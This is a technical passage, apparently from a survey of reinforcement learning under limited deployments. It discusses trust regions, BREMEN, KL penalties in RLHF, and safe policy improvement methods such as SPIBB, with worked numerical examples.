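Whether this helps depends on the policy advantage $\mathbb{A}$, which is how much better the choices of $\pi'$ are than those of $\pi$, on average over the states that $\pi$ visits. The learner can estimate $\mathbb{A}$ because its data come from those states. The new policy will visit somewhat different ones, and the proof charges a penalty for that. The gain is at least

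$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A} - \frac{2\alpha\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the largest average advantage or disadvantage of $\pi'$ in any one state. For small $\alpha$, the benefit grows in proportion to $\alpha$ and the penalty in proportion to $\alpha^2$, so a small enough step always helps if $\mathbb{A}$ is positive. Setting $\alpha = (1-\gamma)\mathbb{A}/4R$ guarantees a gain of at least $\mathbb{A}^2/8R$.

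These safe steps are tiny. With $R=1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and a policy advantage of 0.2, $\alpha$ is 0.0005, so the agent follows the new policy about once in 2,000 time steps. The guaranteed gain is 0.005. Even if the advantage stayed at 0.2, it would take 200 updates with this guaranteed gain to go from the worst possible return to the best, or almost 17 years at one deployment a month. The guarantee also depends on a good estimate of $\mathbb{A}$. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that no version of conservative policy iteration yet keeps its step-by-step guarantee with function approximation, which includes neural networks.

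The reasoning behind it has lasted better than the algorithm. As *Safe Policy Iteration* explains, the values estimated for one policy are a good guide to another if both policies visit similar states, and similar policies do. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a method from 2015, applies this idea to neural networks by limiting the KL divergence of each update. From the current policy $\pi_k$, it looks for the policy that solves

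$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s,a \sim \pi_k}\!\left[\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_k(a \mid s)}\, A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_k(\cdot \mid s))\big] \le \delta.$$

Here $A^{\pi_k}(s,a)$ is the advantage of action $a$, meaning how much better it is than $\pi_k$'s average behavior in state $s$. The ratio in front gives more weight to actions that the new policy takes more often than $\pi_k$ does, so the expression is a version of $\mathbb{A}$. The number $\delta$ is the size of the trust region.

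A trust region limits one step, and many steps in a row can carry a policy far away. An online learner can cope with this because it collects fresh data after each step, but an offline learner may take thousands of steps on the same batch. Behaviour regularisation therefore measures distance from the behaviour policy $\pi_b$, however many steps the learner takes:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_b(\cdot \mid s))\big].$$

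A larger $\lambda$ keeps the policy closer to the data. The offline method BRAC uses such a penalty. BCQ, by Fujimoto and colleagues, is stricter. One network generates actions that resemble those in the batch, a second adjusts them within a narrow range, and the agent takes the adjusted action with the highest estimated value.

### How BREMEN works

BREMEN, the algorithm of Matsushima and colleagues, combines a learned model with trust-region steps. Each round goes as follows.

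1. The current policy collects a batch of data without changing. In the first round this policy is random.
2. Five neural networks train on all the data so far to predict the next state from the current state and action.
3. Another network learns to imitate the policy that was just in use, from the newest batch alone. This is behaviour cloning, and it works by shrinking the squared difference between the network's actions and the recorded ones.
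4. The learner restarts its policy from this clone, with random noise around the clone's actions.
5. The policy practises on imagined rollouts, in which one of the five models, picked at random at each time step, predicts what happens next. After each set of rollouts the learner takes one trust-region step. It takes 2,000 steps in all, or 6,000 on Hopper.
6. The resulting policy goes into use, and the next round begins.

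The ensemble makes model errors harder for the policy to exploit, because a movement that works only because of one model's error will usually fail under another. Five models generally did better than one or three, while ten brought no further gain. The algorithm also requires a known reward function, which it uses to score any imagined state exactly.

BREMEN's objective has no term for the behaviour policy. The learned policy stays near the data because it starts from a clone of the behaviour policy and then takes a limited number of small steps. In a later version of the paper by Matsushima and colleagues, a variant that did not restart from a clone still learned on two of four tasks, but it made little progress on Hopper and Walker2d, where an episode ends if the robot falls. Another variant, which replaced the clone with an explicit KL penalty, drifted further from the last deployed policy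 than BREMEN did.

### What it achieved, and what came later

The main experiments, from 2020, used four robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Ant and HalfCheetah got 5 deployments each, and Hopper and Walker2d got 10. Each deployment collected either 100,000 or 200,000 steps, and the results are averages over five random seeds. BREMEN learned successful policies on all four robots. The comparison methods were BCQ and BRAC, rerun after every deployment, and two online methods held to the same schedule, SAC and ME-TRPO. ME-TRPO also trains on an ensemble of models but does not restart from a clone. Matsushima and colleagues report that the comparison methods often made little or no progress. SAC seems to have been an exception on HalfCheetah. They write in an appendix that it was the only method BREMEN did not beat on a variant of that task, and that the main results show the same trend.

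Single-batch tests help explain the failures. The table shows average returns on HalfCheetah after training on one fixed dataset collected by a partly trained policy.

| | 1,000,000 steps | 100,000 steps | 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy that collected the data | 4,126 | 4,066 | 4,138 |
| Behaviour cloning alone | 4,281 | 4,266 | 4,230 |
| BCQ | 5,783 | 3,915 | 1,319 |
| BRAC | 7,192 | 2,505 | −597 |
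| ME-TRPO | 1,804 | 2 | −73 |
| BREMEN | 8,055 | 6,095 | 5,823 |

BCQ and BRAC improve on the data when they have a million steps, but with 50,000 they do much worse than simple imitation. A method that makes the policy worse in each round cannot make progress over five rounds. ME-TRPO does badly at every dataset size, although it uses the same kind of models and trust-region steps as BREMEN, which suggests that starting from the clone matters a great deal.

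Staying close to the data hurts performance when the data are poor. On Ant, with a million steps of random behaviour, BREMEN reached a return of 905, while ME-TRPO reached 2,221. Using fewer deployments can also require more data in total. When the researchers varied the batch size on HalfCheetah, the runs that reached a return of 7,000 in fewer deployments generally needed more steps.

Online SAC, with no limit on deployments, needed far less data than BREMEN, and its final policies were sometimes better. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *A Benchmark for Low-Switching-Cost Reinforcement Learning*, consider this too great a sacrifice for fewer deployments. In their setup, a second policy keeps training in the background and replaces the deployed one when a chosen criterion is met. One criterion was that the two policies had become different enough. But switching every 1,000 steps worked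 surprisingly well, and much better than the criteria from the theory of switching cost. At that rate, a million steps would still take a thousand deployments, far too many for a clinic or an app updated monthly.

The closest successor to BREMEN is MUSBO, by Su, Lee and colleagues (2021). It uses two predictions of the next state to judge each imagined step, and multiplies that step's contribution to learning by

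$$\exp\!\big(-\alpha\,\lVert \hat{s}^{(1)} - \hat{s}^{(2)} \rVert\big).$$

The weight is near 1 where the predictions agree, which lets the policy change freely, and falls towards 0 where they disagree. The limit is therefore tighter in places with little data, while a plain KL limit treats all states alike. MUSBO also changes how data is collected, favouring states that its models predict badly. On a running task with batches of 100,000, it scored 550 by the second deployment, while BREMEN needed four or five deployments to reach that score. With ten batches of 50,000 on Hopper, MUSBO learned and BREMEN did not. BREMEN had learned Hopper with larger batches, so the smaller batches are probably part of the reason it failed here. When MUSBO's two changes were tested separately, the weighting improved returns more, and the new way of collecting data improved the models' accuracy more.

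Work since then has moved towards industrial control and robot arms. Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna (2024), in *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search*, designed a method for industrial systems at Siemens that keeps each policy within the range of the collected data while encouraging varied behaviour. *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?* found a simpler way to limit change. One network imitates the collected data, and at each step it proposes several actions, from which the robot takes the one with the highest estimated value. If it proposes $N$ actions, no action can become more than $N$ times as likely as it was under the imitating network. Over 10 to 20 rounds of 200 attempts on six simulated tasks, the full recipe performed up to twice as well as earlier methods. Choosing among proposals clearly beat the more common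 approach of training a separate policy towards high values with a pull towards the data. (A further option, advantage conditioning, tells the policy during training which actions were better than expected.)

These later results come from different tasks and batch sizes, so they cannot be ranked by number of deployments. Only MUSBO includes a direct comparison with BREMEN, and it shows that 5 to 10 deployments can achieve more than they did in 2020, with smaller batches.

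### Testing the return bound

Matsushima and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for BREMEN. It starts from a known bound that compares the true return $J(\pi)$ with the return $\hat{J}(\pi)$ that the learned model predicts:

$$J(\pi) \ge \hat{J}(\pi) - \left[\frac{2\gamma r_{\max}(\varepsilon_m + 2\varepsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4 r_{\max}\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\varepsilon_m$ is the model's error on the states the behaviour policy visits, and $\varepsilon_\pi$ is the distance between the behaviour policy and the new one in the state where they differ most. The distance is total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no possible outcomes.

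BREMEN keeps $\varepsilon_\pi$ down in two ways, by starting from a clone and by taking small steps. Total variation is never more than the square root of half the KL divergence, a result called Pinsker's inequality. A step with a KL limit of $\delta$ therefore moves the policy by at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$, and $T$ steps give

$$\varepsilon_\pi \le \sqrt{D/2} + T\sqrt{\delta/2},$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence between the behaviour policy and its clone.

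If the clone is perfect ($D=0$) and $\delta = 0.01$, each step adds about 0.071. After 15 steps the total is 1.06, which is more than the largest possible distance, 1, so the formula no longer limits how far the new policy can be from the old one. BREMEN used step sizes of 0.05 and 0.1 and took thousands of steps, so $T\sqrt{\delta/2}$ was between 316 and 949.

The bound becomes uninformative after even one step. With BREMEN's discount factor of 0.99, the terms in $\varepsilon_\pi$ add up to $40{,}000 \times r_{\max}\,\varepsilon_\pi$. A single step with a KL divergence of 0.01 makes the penalty about $2{,}800 \times r_{\max}$, while no return can exceed $100 \times r_{\max}$. The proof also assumes that the KL limit holds in every state, but the algorithm enforces it only on average over imagined states.

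The bound supports the method's general approach, because better models, a better clone and smaller or fewer steps all reduce the possible gap between imagined and real returns. The actual steps may also partly cancel out, so a policy can stay much closer to the data than the worst case allows. But the bound guarantees nothing at practical settings. The evidence that BREMEN's limits on policy movement help is experimental, and it comes mainly from the runs that left out the clone.

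### The best policy under a KL penalty

RLHF uses the same kind of penalty as behaviour regularisation, with the reference policy in place of the behaviour policy. Because a whole response counts as one action, the best policy has an exact formula, the one from which DPO starts. To derive it for a single prompt, write out the quantity to maximise:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

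Now define a new policy by multiplying the reference probability of each response by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and dividing by a constant $Z$ so that the results sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Solving for the reward, as in DPO, gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

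Putting this into the first expression makes the reference policy cancel, and what remains is

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique optimal policy.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, to which the reference policy gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The reward model scores the rarer response one point higher, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The rarer response gets a weight of $0.1 \times e^{2} \approx 0.739$, the common one keeps 0.9, and dividing by their sum gives the rarer response a probability of about 0.45. The common response is still more likely, even though the reward model rates it lower. Halving $\beta$ to 0.25 would raise the rarer response's probability to about 0.86, and lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 would raise it to nearly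 1.

In general, the penalty multiplies the odds between two responses by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$. A response that the reference policy never gives will never appear, whatever its score. But a rare response can become the most likely one, despite the penalty, if the reward model overrates it by enough. If the reference policy gives a harmful response once in a thousand times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 5 points above every other response, then with $\beta = 0.5$ its probability rises to about 0.96.

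Staying near the reference policy also helps less when another model wrote the responses that people judged, as in a public preference dataset, because those judgements may cover little of what the reference policy would write.

### Two choices of anchor

When training goes in rounds, the developer has to decide what the penalty should measure distance from. One choice is a fixed starting model. The other is the last deployed model, which is where BREMEN's clone puts its new policy at the start of each round. In the example with two responses, suppose that the reward model stays the same and each round reaches its optimum. The probability of the rarer response is then:

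| After round | Fixed starting model | Last deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.997 |

With the fixed anchor, further rounds change nothing unless the reward model changes. With the moving anchor, each round multiplies the odds by the same factor again, so $n$ rounds have the same effect as one round with $\beta/n$. The moving anchor therefore limits how far the policy moves in each round, but not how far it can move in total.

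The fixed and moving anchors also differ in how they recover from mistakes. Suppose people judge new responses after round 1 and find that neither response in the example is better. A corrected reward model would score them equally. Training against the fixed anchor would then bring the probability of the rarer response back down to 0.1. With the moving anchor it would stay at 0.45, because equal scores leave the policy at its anchor. Only a reward model that favoured the other response would undo the error.

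Moving the anchor to the latest model each round keeps it close to the newest data. After several rounds, the latest human judgements concern responses from the latest model, and a penalty towards a much older one pulls the policy back to responses that people have not rated recently. A moving anchor also allows improvements that lie far from the starting model. It therefore makes sense when each round brings new human judgements that can expose the last round's errors. Without such judgements, moving the anchor only weakens the penalty. Researchers have also tried restarting rounds from intermediate points, such as averages of several models.

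### What a KL limit cannot prevent

A KL limit controls an average, which can stay small even when a policy changes in a serious way. Suppose that a model's chance of giving a certain harmful response to a prompt rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, while the proportions of its other responses stay the same. The KL divergence is about 0.006. The harmless shift from 0.1 to 0.45 in the earlier example has a KL divergence of about 0.41, roughly seventy times as much. But on a service that answers ten million such prompts a day, the harmful responses would increase from about 10 a day to about 10,000.

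Averaging the divergence over prompts hides even more. If the probability of a harmful response rises from 0.001 to 1 on one prompt in 10,000, the divergence on that prompt is 6.9, but this adds only 0.0007 to the average over all prompts. Trust regions in robotics have the same weakness. They average over states, so they can permit a large change in how a robot behaves at the top of a staircase if it is rarely there.

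KL divergence can also be large when nothing important has changed. If a model used to open one response in a hundred with a particular greeting and now opens every response with it, the divergence is at least 4.6 on every prompt. A limit strict enough to rule out the rare harmful response would also rule out this change, along with most useful ones.

Divergence from the reference policy depends only on probabilities, so it cannot distinguish a better answer from a dangerous one. Limiting it also doesn't correct faults that the reference policy already has, because a model that copies a harmful reference exactly has a divergence of zero. Some methods address part of the problem by setting separate limits for each situation. SPIBB, for example, keeps the baseline's probabilities for any action that has too little data. Developers of language models also have to check directly for particular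 harmful responses, including on rare prompts that a random sample of ordinary use would probably miss.

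## Guarantees that a new policy is no worse than the old one

Unlike a KL limit, safe policy improvement is a guarantee about the return itself. The new policy $\pi$ may replace the baseline $\pi_b$ only if the method that produced it ensures

$$\Pr\big(J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_b) - \zeta\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The margin $\zeta$ is the largest drop in return the system's owner will accept, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of a larger drop. Suppose the news app's baseline has a return of 5, with $\zeta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Then at most one in twenty months of logs may lead to a new policy with a return below 4.9. A method that always keeps the baseline also meets this condition, so the difficulty is in improving the policy while still meeting it.

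### Testing a candidate on old data

The most direct approach is to test the new policy before release, using only data from the old one. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) does this in five steps.

1. The user chooses $\delta$ and a minimum return, such as the baseline's.
2. The algorithm sets aside four fifths of the logged trajectories for testing.
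3. It searches the remaining fifth for one candidate policy, the one with the highest predicted return among those likely to pass the test.
4. It uses the test data to compute a lower bound on the candidate's return that holds with probability $1-\delta$.
5. If the bound reaches the minimum, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the baseline stays in use.

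The test data are used for only one test because the chance of a wrong pass can grow with each candidate tested. If two candidates each have a chance $\delta$ of wrongly passing, the chance that at least one does can be as high as $2\delta$, and a search may consider thousands of candidates. With little data, the search tends to pick a policy that looks excellent on the training data but fails the test. The researchers therefore also offer a version that considers only mixtures of a new policy with the initial one.

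The fourth step relies on importance sampling. Each recorded trajectory $\tau$ has a return $R(\tau)$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the algorithm multiplies it by how much more likely the candidate was to take the same actions:

$$X = R(\tau) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

If the candidate is twice as likely as the baseline to take each of the three actions in a recorded trajectory, that trajectory counts eight times. The average of $X$ is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's return, as long as the baseline has some chance of taking every action the candidate might take. But a trajectory with 20 such actions counts about a million times, and a few like it can dominate the average.

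Standard bounds fail on numbers like these because they depend on the largest value that could occur. The same three researchers solved this problem in a companion paper, *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), by capping each weighted return at a threshold $c$. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. With $n$ trajectories, capped average $\bar{Y}$ and capped sample variance $V$, the bound is

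$$J(\pi) \ge \bar{Y} - \sqrt{\frac{2V \ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7c \ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

A high cap makes the last term large, and a low cap reduces $\bar{Y}$. The algorithm uses a twentieth of the data to choose the cap and the rest to compute the bound.

The researchers tested this on 100,000 trajectories from a simulated car that has to climb a hill. The weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but values above a billion were possible. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, gave a 95 per cent lower limit of −5,831,000, which is useless for a return that cannot be negative. The new bound, with weighted returns capped at around 100, gave 0.154.

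This bound makes no assumption about the shape of the data, so it is cautious. In 100,000 trials with artificial heavy-tailed data, it never exceeded the true mean, although it was allowed to do so 5 per cent of the time. A bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate how much the average varies, had an error rate of about 5 per cent. Thomas and colleagues call a method "semi-safe" if it uses the bootstrap or a t-test, because its guarantee then depends on an assumption that is reasonable but false. Such methods can approve improvements with less data. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) uses the bootstrap in a loop that replaces the current driving policy only if the candidate's lower bound exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. The rule treats the current policy's estimate as exact, so it could accept a worse policy if that estimate happens to be too low.

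Even the cautious version changes policies faster than conservative policy iteration, which needed more trajectories to make a single change on Thomas and colleagues' gridworld than their whole experiment covered. However, the guarantee for each update weakens over many updates. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the bound on the chance of at least one bad policy in $k$ updates to $k\delta$.

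The Seldonian framework extends the same approach to any measurable requirement. (The name comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels.) The user writes each requirement as a function $g_i$ that is zero or negative when a policy behaves acceptably. An algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ that learns from data $D$ must then satisfy

$$\Pr\big(g_i(\mathcal{A}(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta_i \quad \text{for every } i,$$

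and it must be able to return no solution. The app's owner could require that the return does not fall and, separately, that no more readers than before delete the app. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) applies this kind of test to a safety measure, using importance sampling and a t-test. HC-RLHF brings the framework to language models.

### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

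A pre-release test accepts or rejects a whole policy. If a candidate is better in most states and much worse in a few, the test may reject all of it. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, instead decide separately for each state and action. Their method, SPIBB, counts how often each pair occurs in the data, and copies the baseline wherever the count $N(s,a)$ is below a threshold $N_\wedge$:

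$$\pi(a \mid s) = \pi_b(a \mid s) \quad \text{if } N(s,a) < N_\wedge.$$

In each state, the remaining probability goes to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated value. A looser variant may also lower the probability of a rarely sampled action, but may not raise it.

The table shows one improvement step in a single state. It extends an example by Laroche and colleagues to two later methods, with made-up counts and a threshold of 20.

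| | Count | Estimated value | Baseline | SPIBB | Looser SPIBB | Soft-SPIBB | Decision points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 100 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 3 | 100 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Action 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Average value, as estimated | | | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.35 | 3.0 |
| Average value if action 4 is really worth 1 | | | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

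An ordinary learner would always choose action 4, because it has the highest estimated value. If that action's four trials were lucky and its true value is 1, the ordinary learner does worse than the baseline, while all four cautious methods still do better.

In theory, the threshold has to be very high. For $S$ states, $A$ actions and returns of at most $V_{\max}$, an ordinary learner can safely do without the baseline once every pair has a count of

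$$N_\wedge = \frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2} \log \frac{2SA\,2^{S}}{\delta}.$$

One of the test environments was a grid of 25 squares with four actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and returns of at most 1. With $\zeta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula sets the threshold at about 8.2 million samples per state-action pair, but the experiments mostly used thresholds between 5 and 20. At 20, the guarantee allows a loss of roughly 128, far more than the maximum return of 1. The evidence that SPIBB is safe at practical thresholds therefore comes from experiments.

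The evidence is fairly strong for small problems. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets for the grid, where the baseline's return was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6. They measured the average result over all runs and over the worst 1 per cent. Ordinary batch learning improved on the baseline on average but quite often produced terrible policies, sometimes from very large datasets, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice. SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline even in the worst runs, apart from slight losses with low thresholds and only 10 trajectories. A competing method that lowers the reward of rare actions matched SPIBB's average when its penalty was set to 0.003, but behaved like ordinary learning at 0.002 and produced policies that did not pursue the goal at 0.004.

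SPIBB's usefulness depends on the baseline. In randomly generated environments with 50 states, ordinary learning easily beat a poor baseline, and SPIBB was too cautious when there was little data. When the baseline was close to optimal, only the SPIBB methods remained safe in the worst 1 per cent of runs.

In larger problems, the same state rarely occurs twice, so exact counts are useless. In a simulated helicopter task, Laroche and colleagues counted similar states instead and trained a neural network on 10,000 to 30,000 recorded steps. Without SPIBB, the network did worse than the baseline on average and got the worst possible score in its worst tenth of runs. A threshold of 1 improved the average, and a threshold of 8 also improved the worst tenth.

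### Softer limits and fewer changes

SPIBB treats an action with 19 samples like one with none, and an action with 20 like one with a million. Soft-SPIBB, from Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaces the cut-off with a budget for each state:

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_b(a \mid s)\big| \le \varepsilon.$$

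Here $e(s,a)$ is the uncertainty about an action, which shrinks as one over the square root of its count. Changing an action's probability therefore uses more of the budget when the action is rare in the data. The table takes $e$ as $1/\sqrt{N}$, which gives 0.1 or 0.5, and sets the budget $\varepsilon$ at 0.2. This is enough to raise the probability of action 4, which is promising but rare, from 0.2 to 0.35. SPIBB would never allow that increase. If action 4 turns out to be bad, the softer method loses some of its advantage.

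Decision-point learning (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024, *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*) is more restrictive about what it changes. An action qualifies only if it has enough samples and looks at least as good as the baseline's average. That average is 2.6 in the table, so only action 3 qualifies. Where no action qualifies, the policy returns "defer" and leaves the decision to whoever made it before. The guarantee depends on the number of well-sampled state-action pairs rather than the number of possible states. For the 25-square grid with a threshold of 20, this lowers the permitted loss from about 128 to 12 or less, which is still far above the largest possible return.

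Deferring suits clinical work because a doctor can review a short list of proposed changes. Sharma and colleagues tested their method on records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, where it deferred more than 95 per cent of the time. It was also the only method they tested with a higher estimated return than the clinicians'.

### Sepsis treatment within the range of the records

A policy can choose familiar actions at every step and still lead a patient into a condition that the records hardly cover. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a "guardian", a classifier that flags combinations of patient state and treatment outside the range of the data. The policy trains inside a learned model of patients and must keep its expected number of flagged combinations below a limit.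 It must also respect medical limits on blood oxygen (at least 92 per cent) and urine output.

The data came from 18,923 intensive-care stays with sepsis, divided into four-hour steps. At each step the policy chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. Its choices matched the clinicians' at a rate of 0.00004 without the guardian and 0.55 with it. The estimated mortality was 1.38 per cent, compared with 6.32 per cent under the treatment patients actually received.

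Nobody treated a patient with this policy, and a 78 per cent drop in estimated mortality is large enough to cast doubt on the estimate. Adding the guardian to two other learning methods raised their estimated mortality slightly, from 4.86 to 5.53 per cent in one case. The theory also has a different aim from SPIBB's. It bounds how often the policy leaves the range of the data and how far the policy falls short of the best one within its limits, but it does not directly compare the policy with the clinicians. The experiments used a simpler classifier than the one in the main proof.

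### Limits on losses during data collection

SPIBB and the pre-release test protect whoever meets the next policy, but they do not make that policy collect informative data. Conservative exploration, which researchers first studied in bandit problems, lets a learner take risks as long as its cumulative reward stays above a fixed share of what the baseline would have earned. After every round $K$, it requires

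$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(\pi_k) \ge (1-\alpha)\,K\,J(\pi_b).$$

Suppose the baseline earns 100 a month and $\alpha$ is 0.05, so the total must average at least 95 a month. An experimental policy might earn as little as 60. If the learner starts with the baseline, it has to wait until the eighth month to try the experimental policy, when the total would be $7 \times 100 + 60 = 760$, exactly the minimum. If it instead starts with a policy already found to earn 110, it can experiment in the fourth month. In practice the learner does not know these returns, so it uses lower bounds and goes back to the baseline whenever the bound on the total would fall below the minimum.

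This rule suits a business that can offset a bad month with good ones. It suits a clinic much less well, because earlier patients' good results do not help those treated in a bad month.

The Safe DE-RL setting of Huang and colleagues limits every deployment instead:

$$J(\pi_{i+1}) \ge J(\pi_i) - \varepsilon.$$

The proposed method trains two policies on all the data so far. One is pessimistic and avoids uncertain actions, while the other explores them. Each new trajectory follows the exploring policy with probability $\alpha$ and the pessimistic one otherwise. If the pessimistic policy earns an average reward of 100, the exploring one earns 40 and $\alpha$ is 0.05, the deployment earns 97 on average. Collecting the same amount of exploratory data as the exploring policy would alone takes about $1/\alpha$ times as many trajectories, or 20 times in this example, but no more deployments. This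 suits a service with many users and slow releases. Individual users who get the exploring policy still bear its full risk. As with a moving anchor, small permitted losses can also add up over several deployments.

### Where the guarantees fall short

Like a KL limit, these guarantees do not remove the baseline's faults. If a clinician's policy includes a harmful treatment for a rare condition, SPIBB copies it because data on that condition are scarce. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) studies a stricter goal, the largest improvement that holds in every environment consistent with the data. Its proofs include an example where keeping the baseline is a valid solution even though a better policy exists.

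Importance sampling and SPIBB also need the baseline's action probabilities, which doctors cannot state for their own decisions. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate these probabilities from how often each action occurs in the data. They prove that a guarantee still holds, but with a larger margin. On the 25-square grid with 1,000 trajectories, the extra margin would be about 16, again far more than any possible return, but they found little loss of performance in their experiments. Sharma and colleagues estimated the baseline on a larger grid, using data from an expert who made systematic mistakes in a few states, and found a clear drop in SPIBB's worst-case results. Estimating the baseline may therefore be safe in some settings, but we cannot predict which ones from these results.

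Importance sampling can require exponentially more data for long tasks. Long tasks also widen SPIBB's margin, which grows in proportion to the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ if the largest possible return stays fixed, and with the square of the horizon if that return grows with the horizon. Soft-SPIBB's general bound grows with the cube of the horizon, although Simão and colleagues report that its results look closer to linear in practice.

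The guarantees also depend on the future resembling the past. Thomas and colleagues point out that the guarantees are only approximate when the environment changes, which is why companies often retrain advertising policies every day.

The most serious limitation is that the methods treat the logged reward as the true goal. Yan and colleagues reward low scores on a standard measure of organ failure. They note that a good score does not ensure that every intermediate state is safe, so they added the limits on oxygen and urine output. The Seldonian framework lets users add such requirements, and Satija, Thomas, Pineau and Laroche combined it with SPIBB in *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021), but someone still has to think of each requirement and measure it. In RLHF, a guarantee about the reward model's score would not rule out overoptimisation.

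The two main mechanisms are also hard to apply directly to language models. Long responses almost never repeat word for word, so SPIBB would have too few samples of nearly every response and would return the old model. If a new model is 5 per cent more likely than the old one to choose each of a response's 200 word pieces, the importance weight is about 17,000. But unlike doctors, developers can generate responses from the new model and have people judge them before any user sees one.

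## Choosing what data each deployment collects

Caution can keep a learner from collecting the data it needs to improve. SPIBB copies the baseline wherever data are scarce, so the next deployment takes the same rare actions just as rarely, and data on them stay scarce. A policy that always picks the action with the highest estimated value can get stuck too. Suppose 40 per cent of readers would click on the news app's science articles and 30 per cent on its sports articles. In the first month the app shows science only ten times, and by bad luck just one reader clicks. The next policy drops science, so no later batch contains the clicks that would correct the estimate. Growing-batch learning corrects overestimates, because the policy takes the overrated action and the new data lower its estimated value, but an underestimate can last indefinitely.

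A deployment should therefore also include some actions that don't look best at the moment. Methods differ in how they choose these actions and in who bears the risk if they turn out badly.

### The cost of passive data collection

In medicine or education, engineers may have to fix the data-collecting policy before any data arrive, so that the people responsible can approve it. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, call this passive data collection and ask how much data it takes to find an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, the worst case requires at least on the order of

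$$\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

episodes, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. This holds even for the best passive policy, which acts uniformly at random.

The factor $A^{\min(S-1,H)}$ is $10^{30}$ with 10 actions, 30 steps and at least 31 states, but only 10,000 if there are five states, however long the task. The proof uses a combination lock, much like the 30-step task with its single correct sequence. The lock can't have more stages than there are states or steps, so the smaller number sets the exponent. The bound is nearly tight, because taking random actions and then doing ordinary planning on the estimated transition probabilities needs only polynomially more episodes than the bound requires.

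The result assumes that whoever chooses the policy knows nothing about the environment and that the policy depends only on the current state. The bound is for the hardest environment of a given size. A mixture of policies breaks the assumption about the current state, because when an agent follows one policy for a whole episode, its actions also depend on which policy it drew. But Huang and colleagues' lower bound covers mixtures, and it also shows that a single deployment is not enough for long tasks. The disadvantage of passive data collection disappears in bandit problems, which have only one step, and when a simulator lets the learner sample any state and action directly.

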